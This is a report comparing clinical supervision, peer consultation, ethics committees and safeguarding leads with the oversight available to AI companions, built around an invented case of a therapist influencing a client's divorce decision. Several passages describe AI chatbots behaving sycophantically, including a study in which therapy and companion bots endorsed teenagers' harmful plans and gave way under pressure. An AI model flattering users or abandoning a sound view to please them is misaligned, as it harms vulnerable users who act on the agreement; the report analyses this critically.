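# Clinical supervision, peer consultation and ethics committees as supports for practitioner judgment, and what AI tutors and companions have in their place

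## What supports a practitioner's judgment when the code gives no answer

Clinical supervision, peer consultation and ethics committees let therapists, teachers and clinicians think through a difficult case with someone else. *The functions of supervision*, an essay from the education site infed, traces supervision, the oldest of the three, to nineteenth-century charities in Europe and North America, which sent volunteers to advise poor families and put an overseer in charge of the volunteers. Psychoanalysts made supervision a central part of their training from the 1920s, and by the early 1950s many experienced counsellors wanted a fellow practitioner to consult about their own work. Hospitals have since set up ethics committees, and English schools appoint a senior member of staff to deal with concerns about children's safety. People now also take their troubles to AI tutors, companions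 and health chatbots, and some companies use clinicians, monitoring software or expert councils alongside these systems.

In this report, a practitioner is a therapist, counsellor, clinician or teacher who is accountable for the care or learning of particular people. Codes of ethics settle many of the questions practitioners face. For example, they forbid having sex with clients or borrowing money from them. But they don't settle some ordinary cases, such as the following invented one.

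### The divorce case

For five months, a therapist has had weekly sessions with a client who is considering divorcing her husband. In one session she says that the marriage ended years before anybody admitted it, and he recognises the sentence as one he said to her in the spring. In his notes he finds two more of his remarks about the husband that she has since repeated, each time more firmly than he did. She wants to see a lawyer soon, and their next session is in a week.

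BACP's *Ethical Framework for the Counselling Professions 2026* (2026) became mandatory for all members of the British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy in November 2026. Its twelve principles include doing no harm, acting in the client's best interest and respecting people's right to make their own decisions. Competence appears in a separate list of responsibilities. CAMFT's *Code of Ethics* (2025), which binds members of the California Association of Marriage and Family Therapists, requires therapists to advise clients, "when clinically appropriate", that decisions about separation and divorce are theirs. Therapists may not exert undue influence, and they must keep trying to notice how their own values and beliefs affect the therapy. South Carolina LLR, the state's licensing department, requires therapists to tell clients clearly that marital status is the client's decision,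 without the qualification "when clinically appropriate".

The therapist can follow all of this and still not know what to do next week. He can tell her that the decision is hers, but she will probably agree with that too, as she has with everything else. He can point out that she is using his words, which may free her to disagree, or may suggest to her in the middle of a very bad year that she can't think for herself. He can keep his opinions to himself from now on, but she will still hold the ones she has already adopted. He can present the husband's side for balance, but he would still be influencing her. Or he can refer her to a colleague just when she has to decide.

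He cannot tell from the principles which of these to choose. Respect for her decisions gives him equal reason to tell her where an opinion came from and to take her at her word when she calls it hers. Harm may follow if she leaves a marriage on a judgment that isn't her own, or if a therapist's scruples keep her in a bad one. He may also be wrong that the opinion came from him, since therapists often repeat clients' thoughts back to them and he may have first heard the sentence from her.

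BACP does offer a procedure, which begins by asking the member to consider discussing the issue with the person the decision affects, and to listen to that person's view. This is good advice in most dilemmas, but it is less reliable here, because a client who has started to agree with her therapist may also agree that he has not influenced her.

CAMFT concedes that no set of standards can expressly cover every conceivable situation, and BACP tells members that there is often no "right" or "wrong" answer. Both then direct the therapist to other people. BACP wants members to write out their rationale for ethical decisions, and the last of its six questions is how the member reviewed the process, "and with whom". CAMFT holds that conduct must satisfy the judgment of one's peers as well as one's own. The divorce case shows why this matters. Deciding whether the influence was undue means judging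 the therapist, and so far only the therapist is doing that. If he went through a divorce himself, his dislike of the husband may be countertransference, an emotional reaction to a client that comes especially from the therapist's own history. He is badly placed to tell whether he is reacting that way or seeing the situation clearly.

### The five supports

Clinical supervision is regular, structured discussion of a practitioner's own cases with a designated supervisor. It has administrative, educational and supportive functions. BACP's *Ethical Framework 2026 Glossary of Terms* (2026) describes it as specialised professional mentoring for people who do challenging work with others. *The characteristics of effective clinical and peer supervision in the workplace*, a review of 135 papers by Rothwell, Kehoe and colleagues (2019), opens with a definition from the American textbook writers Bernard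 and Goodyear, who describe an evaluative relationship that extends over time and serves both to improve the junior person's work and to monitor its quality. The therapist in the divorce case would probably speak more freely to a mentor than to an evaluator. This is one reason it matters that BACP requires supervision to be independent of line management. A manager who supervises also has to answer to the organisation.

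In consultation, a practitioner asks a colleague or an expert for a view on one case and keeps responsibility for the decision. It may be a ten-minute phone call.

In a peer group, practitioners of similar standing meet regularly to discuss one another's cases or lessons. Rothwell and colleagues call this peer supervision and note that it does not require a senior colleague to be present. The definition they use comes from the Psychology Board of Australia, which was defining "peer consultation" but began with the words "supervision and consultation", so the name a profession gives an arrangement is a poor guide to how it works.

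An ethics committee is a standing body in a hospital or other institution that advises on hard cases. This advice is called ethics consultation, whether it comes from the full committee, a small team or one consultant. Ethics committees in professional associations have a different role. CAMFT's Ethics Committee receives and investigates complaints against members, so a therapist would not go there for help with an upcoming session.

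A designated safeguarding lead (DSL) is the senior member of staff in an English school who receives and acts on concerns about a child's safety. Teachers must use this support. The government's summary of its statutory guidance, *Keeping children safe in education* (2026), instructs staff to act immediately on any concern and report it to the DSL or a deputy. The full guidance, in force since September 2026, requires all staff, including those who do not work directly with children, to read the part that sets out these duties.

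| Support | Who starts the exchange | Regular? | Does it bind? | Who remains responsible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinical supervision | Nobody needs to: the sessions are in the diary | Yes | Usually advice to a qualified practitioner; a trainee may get instructions | The practitioner, with whatever share the supervisor has agreed to or the law imposes |
| Consultation | The practitioner | No | No | The practitioner |
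| Peer group | The members, who bring cases to a fixed meeting | Yes | No | The member whose case it is |
| Ethics committee | Someone involved in the case, often a clinician | The committee is permanent; its advice comes case by case | Usually not | The treating clinician |
| Safeguarding lead | The member of staff who has the concern | No, whenever a concern arises | Reporting is compulsory | The lead for acting on the report; all staff for the child's safety |

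Who starts the exchange matters most when the practitioner has not noticed the problem. Our therapist happened to recognise his own sentence. Had he missed it, he would have had no reason to ring a colleague, but a supervisor who had heard about this marriage every fortnight since the spring might have remarked that he was describing the husband more and more harshly. The two associations differ on supervision. BACP requires practising members to have regular supervision, however experienced they are, and to consult their supervisors about ethical dilemmas. CAMFT's rules on supervision deal largely with students, trainees and associates who are not yet licensed, and it asks therapists in general to use consultation. A licensed therapist in California may well have to notice the problem first and then decide to consult someone.

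The last column simplifies who is responsible for clients. BACP requires members to agree with their supervisors on who holds key responsibilities for clients, which suggests that the answer varies. In California, supervisees' clients are formally the employer's clients. Still, every row has an identifiable person who must answer for what happens to the client.

The divorce case would not normally reach the last two supports. A private therapist has no hospital committee to turn to, and influence over an adult's opinion of her husband is not a safeguarding matter. If the client mentioned that her husband hits their son, the therapist would have to meet BACP's duties on reporting child abuse before considering whether the client's opinions were her own.

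### The same case before an AI companion

Suppose the woman has no therapist and talks most evenings to an AI companion, a chatbot designed or used for friendship, romance or emotional support. This definition includes general assistants when people use them that way, as many do. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that users bring ChatGPT "deeply personal decisions". After three weeks, the woman repeats a judgment of her husband that first appeared in one of the companion's replies.

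The influence can also start with the user. AI models tend towards sycophancy, which means agreeing with and flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. For example, a user complains about her husband, the companion agrees in slightly stronger terms, and she starts from those terms the next evening. After enough evenings, it will be hard to tell from the transcript or her memory whose opinion it was.

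During a conversation, the companion can draw on what has been said, any stored memory of earlier conversations, and its training. Developers now write down part of what they want training to instil. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its model Claude, and the company uses the text in training. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* presents a comparable document as the company's formal framework for how its models should follow instructions and resolve conflicts. The companion also has instructions from the developer and from the business whose product it runs in. Anthropic may add guidance on particular matters such as medical advice, often because the guidance contains knowledge or context that Claude lacks by default. Some products also add tools or monitors, such as a filter that looks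 for talk of suicide, a second model that checks replies, or a way to reach a human being, but others may have none of these.

An AI's training and instructions correspond to a therapist's education and code, not to a second party such as a supervisor. The instructions resemble a code closely enough to leave the same gap. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that ChatGPT should not answer the question "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" but should help the user think by asking questions and weighing pros and cons. This is nearly the same as CAMFT's rule on divorce, and like that rule it covers a user who asks for a verdict but not one who arrives with a verdict the chatbot has already supplied. A list of pros and cons can also favor one choice as strongly as an opinion would.

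*The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* (Clark, 2025) examines how ten therapy and companion bots respond when a user wants agreement. Clark, a physician at Boston University, posed as three troubled teenagers and presented each bot with six proposals that he expected any competent clinician to oppose, such as dropping out of school or dating a 24-year-old teacher. He praised the bots for being supportive and pressed them for a clear stance. He reports 19 endorsements in 60 opportunities, though his tables add up to 20. Of the two companion bots, Nomi AI endorsed five of the six proposals and Replika endorsed three. Several bots raised concerns at first but gave way when pressed, and one replied that it was there to listen and support "no matter what".

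The study is small, one person chose the bots and played all the teenagers, and companies have since replaced many of the models, so its rates are weak evidence about products on sale today. The finding most relevant to the divorce case is that a bot could start a conversation with the right view and give way within half an hour, with nobody else present to notice. Clark adds that such bots typically could not alert a parent or an authority, and could only express concern and list resources.

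BACP forbids members to outsource their decisions to AI tools, and CAMFT holds therapists accountable for every clinical decision in which they use one. Both rules presuppose a therapist, so when the woman talks to a companion on her own phone, neither association has a member to discipline. The Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* argues from this point that Anthropic gives Claude the discretion of a professional with "no license to revoke, no liability to attach", and no body that bears the consequences of a bad call. This is right about the model, but too strong if it means that nobody can be held to account, since Clark mentions that people have sued companies over what their chatbots told users. Such lawsuits come long after the conversation, though, while a therapist's supervisor may be able to help before the next session.

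### Five questions for comparing the arrangements

Some writers have proposed that AI systems should have supervision much as clinicians do. Whether a particular arrangement counts as supervision depends on details that the word leaves out. The five questions below are this report's own test for such arrangements, and no professional body has issued them. They apply unchanged to a supervisor, a committee, an alert system or a second model.

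1. What does the second party see? A supervisor mostly hears the therapist's account, and a therapist who has not noticed the echo will leave it out. Software can read every word of a chat, so an AI product could do better here than most supervision does. It could also do worse, if the monitor reads single messages, because no single message in the divorce case is alarming.

2. Is it independent of the first? A colleague who shares the therapist's view of marriage may find nothing odd in his remarks. A second model with the same training may share the first one's blind spots in the same way, and a reviewer whose employer profits from long conversations has an interest of a different kind.

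3. Does it come in time? Rothwell and colleagues found scant evidence on how often supervision should happen, but most of the studies they reviewed favoured sessions between weekly and fortnightly. That suits a client who comes once a week, unless she sees the lawyer first. A companion replies within seconds and may hear from her again the same night.

4. Can it change what happens? A supervisor can usually only persuade. A safeguarding lead can call in outside agencies, and a monitor may have the power to block a reply before the user reads it. An expert who sees everything, promptly, and can alter nothing is a witness.

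5. Does the practitioner, or the system, learn from it? A therapist who finds out that he pushes clients towards leaving can watch for it with the next couple, and nobody else's clients benefit. A chatbot's underlying model does not normally change during a conversation; the company has to change it, and then the change reaches everyone who uses it. After an update in 2025 made ChatGPT too agreeable, OpenAI withdrew the update and altered how it uses feedback from users. That protected later users. It did nothing for anyone who had already acted on the flattery.

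## Running a clinical supervision session

Brigid Proctor, drawing on her experience of probation work and counselling, gave supervision three functions. The normative function is to keep the work safe and up to professional standards, so the supervisor monitors and assesses it and the supervisee accounts for it. The formative function is to develop the supervisee's skill and understanding. *Interprofessional supervision* (Martin, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) divides the formative function into tasks such as carrying out an assessment, decisions such as where to refer someone, and reflection on practice. The restorative function is to help the supervisee recover from the strain of the work.

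Alfred Kadushin, who wrote about social work, used an older division from the 1920s into administrative, educational and supportive functions. He defined each function by a problem and a goal, as *The functions of supervision* explains. Each of his functions corresponds closely, but not exactly, to one in the other scheme.

| Proctor | Kadushin | Where they differ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normative: safe work that meets professional standards | Administrative: staff follow the agency's policies and procedures | Kadushin assumes an employer. Proctor's version also fits a therapist in private practice |
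| Formative: the supervisee develops skill and understanding | Educational: the supervisor dispels ignorance and improves skill | Kadushin starts from what the worker lacks |
| Restorative: the supervisee recovers from the strain of the work | Supportive: the worker's morale and job satisfaction improve | Kadushin is concerned with how the worker feels about the job, Proctor more with what the cases do to the person |

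Westergaard, who writes about supervision for people in helping roles, treats the two sets of terms as equivalent. That is nearly right for the second and third rows. The difference matters more in the first row, because our therapist has no agency whose policies he could break, so under Kadushin's definition his supervisor would have little to oversee. The supervisor is still an evaluator under Proctor's wording, though. A table in *Evaluation of an inter-professional training program for student clinical supervision in Australia* lists performance assessment under the first function in both schemes.

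Supervisors don't get equal guidance on all three. Simpson-Southward, Waller and Hardy (2017), in *How do we know what makes for ‘best practice’ in clinical supervision*, compared 52 published models of one-to-one supervision for psychotherapists. Of these, 88% dealt with the supervisee's learning, 62% with the emotional effects of the work, and 58% with managerial or ethical responsibilities. A supervisor who followed one of the other 42% would have no prompt to ask whether the therapist was influencing the client properly.

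### Setting up the arrangement

Supervision starts with a contract. Ontario's regulator of psychotherapists defines supervision as a contractual relationship, according to the *Clinical Supervision Self-Assessment* (2025) from CCPA, Canada's counselling association. The contract should set out what the sessions are for, who is responsible for what, what records the two will keep, what clients will learn about the arrangement, and whether the supervisor will report on the supervisee to anybody. The last item is easy to leave vague. Rothwell and colleagues describe one study in which supervisees did not realise that their sessions were for reflection rather than for assessing their competence, which presumably made them careful about what they said.

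Simpson-Southward and colleagues found contracts suggested in only 23% of the supervision models they compared, and the evidence for contracts is mixed. Cook and Ellis, who surveyed 310 American supervisees working towards a licence, found that inadequate supervision was less common where there was a contract. *An evaluative study of clinical supervision* (1999), a survey of 201 nurses in an English health trust, found no relationship between having a contract and the benefits nurses reported. Both surveys are correlational, and careful supervisors may be more likely to write contracts. The case for a contract rests more on fairness, because a supervisee should know who else will hear of a mistake before he admits it.

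The pair then settle how often to meet. Of the studies that Rothwell and colleagues reviewed, one put the minimum at monthly, while another found anything less than fortnightly insufficient. In a third, supervisees thought supervision more effective when they spent at least an hour in it. Pairs who meet more often catch problems sooner, but lack of time and heavy workloads are the main barriers to good supervision. Rothwell and colleagues also favour unscheduled conversations when a case can't wait, so the pair should agree in the contract whether the supervisee may ring between sessions.

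In an organisation, whether the supervisor should also be the line manager depends on which function of supervision matters most. A manager knows the organisation's rules and can lighten a caseload or move a client to a colleague, which an outsider can only recommend. But she has to report any risk to the organisation that she hears about. An external supervisor can attend to whatever the supervisee brings, and sessions are less likely to be cancelled because of work pressure. However, she may not know the organisation's guidelines and will rarely have seen the supervisee at work. Rothwell and colleagues suggest either splitting the role among several supervisors or training one person to handle the overlap.

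Supervision can also take place in a group, with a designated supervisor and several supervisees. The members hear about more clients than their own and get several reactions to each case. According to an article published by IAHIP, an Irish psychotherapy association, a group can also dilute the supervisor's power and make supervisees more open. One-to-one sessions give each case more time, and some people will admit things to one listener that they would not admit to a group. A mix of the two formats worked best in several of the studies that Rothwell and colleagues reviewed, including studies of midwives, community nurses and dental staff. The dental staff resolved more issues in the group.

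### One session on the divorce case

Suppose the therapist has an hour of individual supervision every fortnight, and the next session is three days before he sees his client again.

The supervisee usually chooses which cases to bring. This makes sense because he knows which ones trouble him, but it leaves out any that should trouble him and don't. A supervisor can guard against that by occasionally asking for a sentence on every current client, or by tracking clients' progress with a questionnaire and asking about those who are getting worse. Only 13% of the 52 models include a suggestion that supervisors track how clients are doing. This time our therapist has noticed his own sentence and puts the case first.

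He can then present it in three ways. In self-report he describes the sessions from memory and notes. This takes no equipment and lets him say what he felt, but the supervisor hears only what he noticed and is willing to tell. A recording gives her the actual words, but the client must consent and she needs time to listen. In live observation the supervisor watches the session and may be able to step in, though her presence can change how both people behave. Simpson-Southward and colleagues found recommendations for reports on sessions in 79% of the models they examined, for recordings in 65% and for live observation in 38%.

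Martin and colleagues find that physiotherapists and speech-language pathologists tend to prefer observation, while psychologists and social workers prefer to talk away from the clinic. Observation gives the supervisor a more objective picture and suits the teaching of skills, while reflective conversation suits the emotional burden of the work. Martin and colleagues recommend both. In the divorce case, a recording from the spring would be very useful because it could show whether the client said the sentence before he did. He has none, so he reads out his three remarks from his notes, with their dates, and then hers.

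*The functions of supervision* lists what the two might explore next: the client, the supervisee's reactions to her, what is going on between her and the supervisee, how he intervened and with what result, and other ways of working. The supervisor begins with the client, asking whether she has said anything good about her husband lately, whether she is afraid of him, and whether she agrees with other people as readily as she agrees with her therapist. The supervisee thinks she does, and mentions that she once changed her mind about a job after a single remark from her sister.

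The supervisor's normative questions are about standards. She asks whether he has told the client that the decision is hers, and he says he did so in the first month. She then asks whether he judged the husband or repeated the client's own judgments back to her. He decides that two of the three remarks were his opinions and that he can't defend them as summaries. His supervisor is probably less kind about this than a friend would be, but more useful. She says she sees no breach so far that would require him to stop seeing this client, but that he should raise the matter with the client before she goes to a lawyer.

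The formative work is on how to raise this with the client. He plans to tell her that she has been using his words and to ask whether he has influenced her. The supervisor suggests trying it and plays the client. "No," she says, "I've always thought that," and he notices that he is relieved and would have left it there. The client agrees so easily that this answer would tell him very little, so they try something else. He will tell her that the remark about the marriage was partly his and that he made it knowing only one side, then ask what she remembers from those years that doesn't fit it. If she can't think of anything, that won't prove anything either, but the question gives her a chance to disagree with him without first having to accuse him.

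*How Does Clinical Supervision Work?* (Milne, Aylott and colleagues, 2008) examined 24 studies in which supervision had achieved its intended result, and supervisors used role-play in 21% of them. They taught or instructed in 75%, gave feedback in 63% and observed the work in 42%. Review or reflection also appeared in 21%, although many therapists would regard it as central to supervision. Most of the studies took place in residential services for people with learning disabilities, where supervisors were teaching staff specific skills, so the proportions may not apply to psychotherapy. They do suggest that talking about a case is often not enough, as with the therapist whose relief became apparent only when he had to say the words.

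Near the end he admits that he has been dreading the next session and has thought of referring the client to someone else. Here the restorative function affects the decision, because the referral, which had looked like an ethical concern, now looks at least partly like a way to avoid the sessions. The supervisor tells him that most therapists discover something like this sooner or later, and that he has had a bad week because he noticed it. If his own divorce comes up, she can ask how it affects his view of the husband, which is a question about countertransference, but she should not start giving him therapy for it. *The functions of supervision* puts the boundary between supervision and counselling at the point where the supervisee's well-being replaces the work as the main concern.

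They agree on an action small enough to check. He will raise his remark early in the next session, offer no further opinions on the husband, and ring the supervisor if the client has already booked the lawyer. The decision stays with him. Each of them writes a short record, without the client's name, of the concern, the options they considered, what he chose and why, and when they will return to it. The record protects him if anyone asks later and stops both of them from remembering a firmer plan than they made.

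When they meet again a fortnight later, they discuss the case first. The supervisor asks what the client said as well as how the session went, because "it went well" could mean either a real disagreement or another quick yes. She may also ask about the supervisee's other clients who are thinking of leaving someone. Without this follow-up, they would not know whether the first supervision session had helped.

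### What supervisees leave out

Supervisors can help only with what supervisees tell them, and supervisees withhold a good deal. *Factors of Supervision and the Impact on Intentional Nondisclosure by Counselors-in-Training* cites a 1996 study by Ladany and colleagues in which 97.2% of trainees had deliberately withheld relevant information from their supervisors. In 2010, Mehr, Ladany and Caskie asked 204 trainees about their latest session only, and 84.3% had withheld something, on average between two and three things. When Cook, Welfare and Romero surveyed trainee counsellors, 60% said they had at some point withheld something significant from their current internship supervisor. The rates probably fall because the questions get narrower. The last is the most worrying because it concerns things the trainees themselves thought important.

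Some of what supervisees withhold is harmless. Žvelc and Žvelc, in *Supervisees’ experience of non-disclosure in psychotherapy supervision*, rank what Ladany's trainees kept back by frequency. Negative reactions to the supervisor came first, followed by personal issues, clinical mistakes and worries about evaluation, with countertransference further down. A trainee has to set priorities and need not share his private life unless it affects the therapy, but hiding a mistake leaves the client unprotected. One of the most common reasons for withholding something was thinking it unimportant, so fear doesn't explain all of the silence. Our therapist might have left out the echoed sentence because it seemed too small to mention.

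Fear of evaluation still explains a lot. Cook and colleagues note that supervisors encourage trainees to talk about whatever matters most for their growth, then use what they hear to evaluate them. The evaluation affects whether a trainee passes the placement, graduates and finds work. In Proctor's terms, the normative function interferes with the restorative one. Psychotherapy Bulletin cites another 1996 study, by Yourman and Farber, in which 47% of supervisees admitted to telling their supervisor what he or she wanted to hear, with moderate to high frequency. Flattery from an AI model resembles this behavior, which is common among people who are being evaluated.

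A supervisor can sometimes tell that a supervisee is withholding something. He brings only cases that are going well, doesn't mention one client for months, or accepts every suggestion at once and changes nothing. Mehr and colleagues found less withholding among trainees who saw their relationship with the supervisor as stronger, and more among anxious trainees. These are correlations, and the stronger relationship may not explain the openness, since a trainee who has made no mistakes may also find it easier to like his supervisor. Recordings help more directly because the supervisor no longer depends on what the trainee chooses to tell. Another remedy is to have one person grade the trainee and another support him, though the grader then knows less. Most of these studies looked at trainees. A qualified therapist who pays his own supervisor has less to lose by being frank, but he may still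 want her good opinion.

### Inadequate and harmful supervision

Supervision can also be inadequate or harmful, and the American psychologist Michael Ellis and his colleagues have tried to measure how often. They call it inadequate when it falls below the profession's minimum standard, or when the supervisor can't or won't improve the supervisee's work, monitor the quality of the service clients receive or keep unsuitable people out of the profession. They call it harmful when the supervisor's behaviour injures the supervisee psychologically, emotionally or physically, or is of a kind known to cause such injury, even if the supervisee doesn't see it as harmful.

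In *Inadequate and Harmful Clinical Supervision*, Hanus, Swords and colleagues (2013) drew up ten criteria for minimally adequate supervision and had 34 experts rate descriptions of bad practice. They then asked 363 supervisees what their supervisors did. By these standards, 93.0% were receiving inadequate supervision at the time and 35.3% harmful supervision, and more than half had received harmful supervision at some point. Ellis, who worked on this study, and Cook later found rates of 77.7% for inadequate supervision and 30% for harmful supervision among 310 supervisees.

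The 93% rate depends heavily on how the researchers defined bad supervision. They compared what supervisees reported with a list, so a supervisee could be content and still count as badly supervised. That may be a merit, since Cook and Ellis found that supervisees often failed to recognise inadequate or harmful supervision as such. But when Cook and Ellis counted supervision as harmful if a harmful description applied even rarely, their rate rose from 30% to 62.3%. That broader definition makes sense for a sexual advance, which is harmful even if it happens once, but less sense for a curt remark. Nobody observed the sessions. The studies support the conclusion that poor supervision is common among American trainees and newly qualified staff, but they hardly establish a precise rate.

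In *Supervisees' Perspectives of Inadequate, Harmful, and Exceptional Clinical Supervision*, people with inadequate supervisors described poor feedback, unavailability and slow or missing responses, while those with harmful ones described neglect and callousness. One supervisor told a supervisee to see a double-booked client immediately, without the client's history, and the client assaulted the supervisee. The Society for Psychotherapy gives other examples of harm, including physical threats, sexual advances and treating a trainee's difficulties as signs of illness. It also reports that trainees thought the supervision they had received was the main influence on how they supervised others, which would let bad habits pass from one generation to the next.

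A supervisee would normally take a problem to his supervisor, but in this position he needs somebody else to tell. The supervision contract can easily name a third person for complaints. A supervisee in private practice can also change supervisors, but a trainee whose supervisor signs off his hours may not be able to.

### Software that flags sessions between meetings

Even a good supervisor who meets her trainee weekly may hear of a client's suicidal thoughts days late. Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Pedagogical AI in Mental Health*, built software to shorten that wait. It takes the video, sound and transcript of a recorded session, and a small language model, Mistral-7B, looks for therapeutic techniques and signs of risk. A formula then produces an urgency score:

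urgency = (0.40 × risk + 0.35 × symptom severity + 0.25 × therapist's inexperience) × (1 + emotional volatility)

Each quantity in the first bracket runs from 0 to 1. If the score is above 0.7, the supervisor immediately gets an alert with the lines of transcript that prompted it. A score between 0.4 and 0.7 moves the session up the queue, and below 0.4 the software gives routine feedback on technique. Talk of suicide or abuse is meant to trigger an alert whatever the score. Including inexperience makes sense because the same client is in more danger with a beginner.

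The developers used 106 depression screening interviews conducted by a virtual interviewer, not therapy sessions, and kept 22 of them for the test. The software identified reflective listening and open-ended questions with 95.5% accuracy but risk with only 63.6%, and with so few interviews the true figure for risk could be anywhere from about 41% to 85%. The labels for techniques and concerns came from pattern-matching rules, so high accuracy may partly mean that the model learned the rules. Five licensed supervisors rated the 22 reports at around four out of five for relevance, triage and usefulness. The promised cut from 72 hours to under 15 seconds compares a typical wait for a weekly meeting with the software's running time, and nobody measured how soon a supervisor acted.

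In one of the developers' worked examples, a client says that all is well while her face shows distress. They present this mismatch as the strongest reason for analysing video, yet it raises her score only from 0.283 to 0.395, just short of the 0.4 that would move her up the queue. They chose Mistral-7B partly because a clinic can run it on its own hardware without sending recordings elsewhere. A newer model might assess risk better, but that alone would not fix the threshold.

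Sharma and colleagues say that AI cannot supervise therapists and that their system only sorts sessions for a human supervisor. Sorting by danger would probably leave the divorce case in the routine pile, and the feedback might even include praise for the therapist's reflective listening. The software also analyses each session in isolation, so it would not connect the therapist's sentence with the client's repetition of it months later.

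## Finding what the practitioner cannot see

It was partly luck that the therapist in the divorce case recognised his own sentence. The main argument for regular supervision concerns the weeks when a therapist notices nothing:

1. Some of a practitioner's errors come from his own needs and history.
2. Those needs also distort the judgment he would use to find the errors.
3. So he will miss some of them, however honestly he reflects.
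4. An outsider who sees the material may notice them, because her needs are different.

The conclusion about reflection follows from the two claims above it. Those claims need evidence, and so does the one about outsiders.

### Countertransference as obstacle and as information

Sigmund Freud introduced the term countertransference in 1910 for the feelings a patient stirs up in the analyst. He saw it as an obstacle, because an analyst's own conflicts limited how far he could get with a patient, and he told analysts to analyse themselves. Two years later he recommended that they first undergo analysis with somebody else, so he had evidently stopped trusting self-analysis alone.

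In 1950 Paula Heimann, an analyst in London, argued that the same feelings are also a source of information about the patient. If our therapist dislikes his client's husband, whom he has never met, Freud would have him look at his own history. Heimann would have him ask whether the client describes her husband in a way that turns people against him. Her sister may dislike the husband for the same reason. Both explanations can be true, and the therapist can't tell which apply by examining the feeling more closely.

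Researchers now tend to use the psychologists Charles Gelso and Jeffrey Hayes's definition of countertransference, which *Therapists' Experiences with Countertransference* gives as reactions to clients that result from therapists' own unresolved conflicts and vulnerabilities. Some researchers measure it by having therapists tick the feelings they had in a session. Others have a supervisor rate what the therapist did, such as colluding with or criticising the client. The checklist works only for feelings the therapist has noticed, so the supervisor's rating is the better measure of a blind spot.

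In 2018 Hayes, Gelso and colleagues pooled the research on countertransference in three meta-analyses. Across 14 studies with 973 participants, therapists with more countertransference reactions had slightly worse results (r = −0.16, 95% confidence interval −0.30 to −0.03). That correlation accounts for less than 3% of the variation in outcomes. Therapists who were better at managing countertransference showed fewer such reactions (r = −0.27, 13 studies), and their clients did better (r = 0.39, nine studies with 392 participants).

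The last figure is the most encouraging for supervisors, but it comes from the fewest people, and results varied a good deal between studies. Causation may also run the other way, since a client who is improving gives the therapist less to manage. The evidence supports the claim that some errors come from the therapist's own needs. On average these errors seem to do modest harm, but they could still harm a few clients badly.

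### Therapists' ratings of themselves

Walfish, McAlister and colleagues (2012), in *An Investigation of Self-Assessment Bias in Mental Health Providers*, asked 129 American clinicians in private practice to rank themselves against colleagues with similar credentials. The average answer was the 80th percentile. A quarter ranked themselves at the 90th or above, and nobody ranked themselves below the 50th. The clinicians believed 77% of their clients improved and fewer than 4% got worse. For comparison, Walfish and colleagues cite research on 6,000 patients in routine care, of whom about a third improved and 8% deteriorated.

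Only 26% of the clinicians they approached replied, and confident clinicians may have been more likely to reply. In a later survey, most of the 195 respondents also rated themselves above their peers, though less extremely. Therapy Meets Numbers' *Where are the below average therapists*, an informal rerun in 2025 with about 50 respondents, reported an average self-rating at the 59th percentile. The bias isn't unique to therapists, since engineers at General Electric once placed themselves at the 78th percentile on average. Clinicians probably overrate their work, as most people do, but none of these surveys shows that their personal needs are the reason.

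In a 2005 study by Hannan and colleagues, which Walfish and colleagues also describe, therapists predicted how their clients would fare. They identified only one of the 40 clients who ended up worse off, and they expected good outcomes for 91% of clients, when the actual figure was 40%. Again the cause could be ordinary optimism, but therapists who are optimistic about their work have little reason to look for errors in it.

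Walfish and colleagues want therapists to track every client with formal measures, which they think is easier than correcting therapists' self-assessment through supervision. Questionnaires can reveal a decline that a therapist would never mention to his supervisor. But they would probably miss the divorce case, because a client who is growing surer of her decision may well report feeling better each week.

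### What a supervisor can notice

A supervisor who has discussed a therapist's work for years knows how he usually practises, so she can ask about any departure from it. Perhaps he always ends sessions on time but runs over with this client, or he rarely gives opinions on people he hasn't met but has given at least two about the client's husband. He may have a good reason for each change, and she should find out whether he had it at the time or thought of it when she asked.

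Strong feeling is another sign, whether it is dread, boredom or an urge to rescue someone. So is a flat report of something dreadful.

Gaps in the account are harder to spot, but a supervisor can find some by asking for ordinary facts. The therapist has probably been listening for only one kind of evidence if, after five months, he can't say what the husband does for a living or what the couple used to enjoy together.

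The supervisor can also watch how the therapist behaves with her. In parallel process, a supervisee re-enacts in supervision a pattern from his sessions with a client. For example, a therapist whose client accepts whatever he suggests starts accepting whatever his supervisor suggests. GoodTherapy's *Understanding parallel process in supervision* quotes the psychologist Terence Tracey, who describes the supervisor's task as making the implicit parts of this process more explicit for the trainee. In the divorce case, she might remark that the therapist has taken up four of her ideas in ten minutes and ask whether his sessions with this client go the same way.

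The evidence for parallel process is thin. *Psychoanalytic Constructs in Psychotherapy Supervision*, a 2010 review, found 17 empirical studies of the working relationship in supervision but only one of parallel process and one of countertransference. *Parallel Process in Multicultural Supervision* (Zetzer, 2015) points to two articles published back to back in 2012, one by Tracey and colleagues with evidence for the phenomenon and one by Watkins questioning it.

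The joke is apt, because a supervisor who expects parallels can find one in almost any session. Our therapist may be agreeing simply because he wants his supervisor's approval. She can check by recalling how he behaves when they discuss his other clients. If he always agrees this quickly, she can't infer anything about this client from his agreement.

### Supervisors have blind spots too

The argument about practitioners applies to supervisors as well. A supervisor may have her own views on marriage, or may be proud of having trained this therapist and slow to notice his faults. If she needs a supervisor, then that supervisor needs one too, and the chain has no obvious end.

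A supervisor who misses many errors can still help if they aren't all the ones the therapist misses. Suppose she and the therapist would each miss 40% of his errors. If their misses are unrelated, only 16% of the errors (0.4 × 0.4) get past both of them. If they miss exactly the same ones, 40% still get through and she has added nothing. Most real pairs will fall somewhere in between. Their misses will overlap more if they trained in the same school, if he chose her because they think alike, or if she hears only his version of events and no recordings. A therapist can reduce the overlap by changing supervisors every few years, but he then loses someone who knows his habits.

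So the claim about outsiders holds only if the supervisor sees enough of the material and her errors differ from his.

### Sycophancy as the counterpart in an AI model

The argument can apply to an AI model whether or not the model has emotions. The model only needs a systematic bias that also affects its reasoning about its own answers. Sycophancy is the obvious candidate because developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers. *Sweet Talkers* (2026), a paper on relationship advice, cites earlier findings that human raters often prefer sycophantic answers to truthful corrections, and that models trained on those ratings do too.

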